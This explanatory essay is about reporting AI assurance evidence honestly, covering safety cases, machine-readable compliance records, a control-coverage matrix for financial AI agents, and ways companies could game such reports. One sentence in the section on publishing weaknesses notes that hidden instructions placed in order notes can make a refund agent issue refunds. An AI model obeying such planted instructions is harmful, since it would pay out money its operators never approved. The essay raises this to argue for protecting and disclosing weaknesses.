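Even with a good summary, buyers still have to work out whether the results add up to an acceptable risk. Engineers in some dangerous industries set out that reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain, for example, requires safety cases for offshore oil platforms. Ross and Pillitteri describe the more general assurance case, a body of evidence organised into an argument that some claim about a system is true.

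For one shop, the claim might be that improper refunds will cost less than $1,000 a month. The argument could have three steps:

1. The filter sends every refund of $100 or more to an employee. The evidence is tests at 99, 100 and 101 dollars.
2. Customers can't get around the filter by splitting a refund. The evidence would be a test of the refund limit per customer, but there isn't one.
3. Employees stop nearly all improper refunds that reach them. The evidence is a covert test in which they stopped 18 of 20.

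The argument fails because its second step has no support, even though the other two have evidence. The third step is also weaker than it sounds, because 20 planted refunds are a small sample. A critic can separately challenge the claim, a step or the evidence for a step, which is difficult with a percentage.

A safety case can become a paperwork exercise too. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Someone who starts from the conclusion can usually find evidence for it, so it helps to have a reviewer whose job is to attack the argument.

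AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board resembles a safety case in some respects. For important or high-risk uses of AI, AIUC wants institutions to write a conclusion about the specific deployment. It would identify the system and its operating limits, the evidence, the remaining risks, the conditions of approval, the person who decides, and the changes that require a new assessment. In AIUC's refund example, the institution, not the assessor or the tool's supplier, decides whether the risk is acceptable.

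The company can report how version 4.2 performed in three shops, but a shop that has raised its review threshold from $100 to $500 has to reach its own conclusion, because nobody has tested that configuration. AIUC also asks for a published example of a deployment that an institution restricted, delayed or rejected because the evidence was too weak. If assessments never lead to a refusal, buyers may wonder whether the assessments affect any decisions.

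### Machine-readable evidence

Filling in all these fields by hand is slow, and the record soon goes out of date. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software produce the record while it trains or runs a model. The proposal uses OSCAL, a NIST format for describing controls and test results. The US government requires OSCAL when it authorises cloud services. The paper adds 16 properties for AI, including one for the reason behind a numerical threshold, one for the remaining risk the organisation accepts, and others that link each test to the risk it addresses.

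They tried this on a credit scoring model with five controls. Four passed. The fifth compared outcomes for different age groups and failed, with a ratio of 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50. The software recorded the failure and opened an item in the repair plan. A report of "100% of controls tested" would have been true even though the model discriminated by age according to its makers' own test. A buyer might also ask why the minimum was 0.50 for age but 0.80 for gender, and the company can record its answer in the new property for justifying thresholds.

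A valid file can still contain a doubtful result. The gender control passed with a ratio of 0.818, but Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also report rates for women and men that give a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two ratios may measure slightly different things. The software checks that the file follows the OSCAL format, but a person has to notice the discrepancy and ask about it.

The second trial was on a model that identifies organs in CT scans. The researchers haven't tried the method on language models, and one of them founded the company that develops the software. The method automatically records only what a computer can measure, so somebody would have to enter the result of an interview or a covert test of employees.

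The *Assessment Engine Coverage Matrix* (2026), part of a framework of controls for AI agents in financial firms, reports this limit openly. A script generates the table from the assessment software. Of 78 controls, the software can check 7 automatically (9%). Another 38 need a human reviewer by design, and nobody has yet written the automatic checks for the remaining 33. Many companies would merge the last two groups under "manual", which would hide the unfinished work.

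Even this table somewhat overstates how much is automated, because it counts a control as automatic if the software can perform at least one of its checks. Only one of the seven, which restricts who can publish an agent, has all its checks automated. The table also lists the individual checks, so a reader can find this out in a few minutes.

### One number for the board

Directors have little time and may ask for a single figure. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security Volume 2* (2024) acknowledges that it is hard to make technical data meaningful to the people who receive it, and recommends considering which measures would lead to necessary action and which ones the recipient will understand best. "Nobody has tested the limit that protects us from about $400,000 of losses a year" is still short, and it is better than "96%" on both counts.

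If the board wants a figure to compare each quarter, the company could report how many controls have passed a test stronger than reading. In the example, 28 passed the first time and 5 more passed after repairs, for a total of 33 of 120, or about 28%. This figure is harder to inflate than the 96%, but it doesn't mean that 72% of the risk remains. AIUC suggests recording a status, such as approved, conditionally approved, restricted or suspended. That may suit a board even better, because it is a decision with conditions attached.

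### The cost of fuller reporting

The company can fill in most of the fields with almost no effort, because it already knows its exclusions, its software version and who paid. Deeper tests and planted faults take much more work. If it takes half a day to plant and remove a fault, 20 faults take 10 days. 80 faults would take 40 days, and with the same 60% success rate the interval would still run from about 48% to 71%.

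Those 40 days are probably better spent on testing the refund limit and the emergency shutdown. An interval of 36% to 81% is wide, but it already shows that a pass is not nearly certain proof. The company could also save time by reading fewer documents about controls that guard against little harm. NIST doesn't expect organisations to use every assessment method on every control, and advises them to balance spending on assessments with spending on the controls.

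A small company with one agent doesn't need the whole table. It could write a dated list of its untested controls and open faults in an afternoon. AIUC likewise reserves its full package of evidence for uses that an institution considers important or high-risk.

### Publishing weaknesses

For a public document, the most serious objection is that it could help attackers. A thief who reads that hidden instructions in order notes can trigger refunds would know how to get one. NIST advises organisations to protect measurement data as carefully as the system it describes, and AIUC recommends giving boards, supervisors, auditors and customers different levels of detail.

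The company could publish the counts and show the names of open faults and untested controls only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. The public version might say "two open faults and four untested controls, which guard against about $480,000 of losses a year". Readers would know what was missing and could ask for it. If the company left these items out entirely, readers could not tell it from a company with no gaps.

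Secrecy also protects some weaknesses better than others. A thief needs only three requests for $80 to find out whether a shop stops split refunds, so hiding the gap for a year would achieve little. Keeping a fault secret makes more sense for the few weeks it takes to repair it.

### Gaming the new fields

Companies can manipulate detection rates and harm estimates as well as coverage. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a badly designed phishing test can make the result look better than it should. Similarly, a company could plant obvious faults and report that its testers caught 19 of 20. It could also describe a quick look at a log as "performing the control again", or estimate that an untested control prevents only $500 of harm a year.

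Outsiders can make each of these measures harder to game. Someone independent of the company's managers could plant the faults and publish them afterwards, so that readers can judge how hard they were to detect. An auditor could choose 10 of the 96 tests at random and repeat them. If the company had invented 12 of its test records, the sample would have about a 76% chance of including at least one. The company could also print last year's harm estimates next to the actual losses. Someone who estimated $500 for a risk that cost $200,000 would then have to explain the difference.

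A company could mislead buyers with the old claim without writing anything false. To mislead them with the new summary, it would more often have to make a specific false statement, which a customer, an insurer or a court could check. The summary won't stop a company that is determined to lie, and an honest company can still make the same mistakes by accident.

### Tried and untried elements

Most parts of the design have a history somewhere, though usually outside AI:

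| Element | Where people have tried it | What is still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and breadth of tests | NIST's guidance for US government systems | Whether buyers of AI products would use the information |
| Machine-readable results | Cloud services for the US government, and two AI systems in trials | Whether it works for language models and agents |
| A table that separates missing checks from manual ones | The coverage matrix for AI agents in finance | Whether companies would publish one about themselves |
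| Planted faults | Software tests, fake phishing emails and audits of AI models | Whether a rate from a few faults applies to a whole catalogue of controls |
| Safety cases | Offshore oil and other dangerous industries | How to argue about a model whose behaviour nobody can fully specify |
| Deployment-specific conclusions | AIUC's proposal to the Financial Stability Board | Whether they lead to better decisions than a certificate |

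Ordering untested controls by harm and listing harms with no control are sensible ideas from risk management, but using them in public summaries of AI safety is a proposal, as is the one-page summary itself. The summary might fail if, for example, buyers skip the table and look for a percentage.

To test this cheaply, researchers could recruit a few hundred people who buy software for their companies and show half of them "96% of controls tested" and the other half the full summary. Both groups would estimate the chance of a serious loss, choose which questions to ask the seller, and decide whether to buy. If the summary worked, the group that saw it would ask about the refund limit. The researchers should also include a safer product with a similar summary, because a format that scared buyers away from every honest seller would also do harm.
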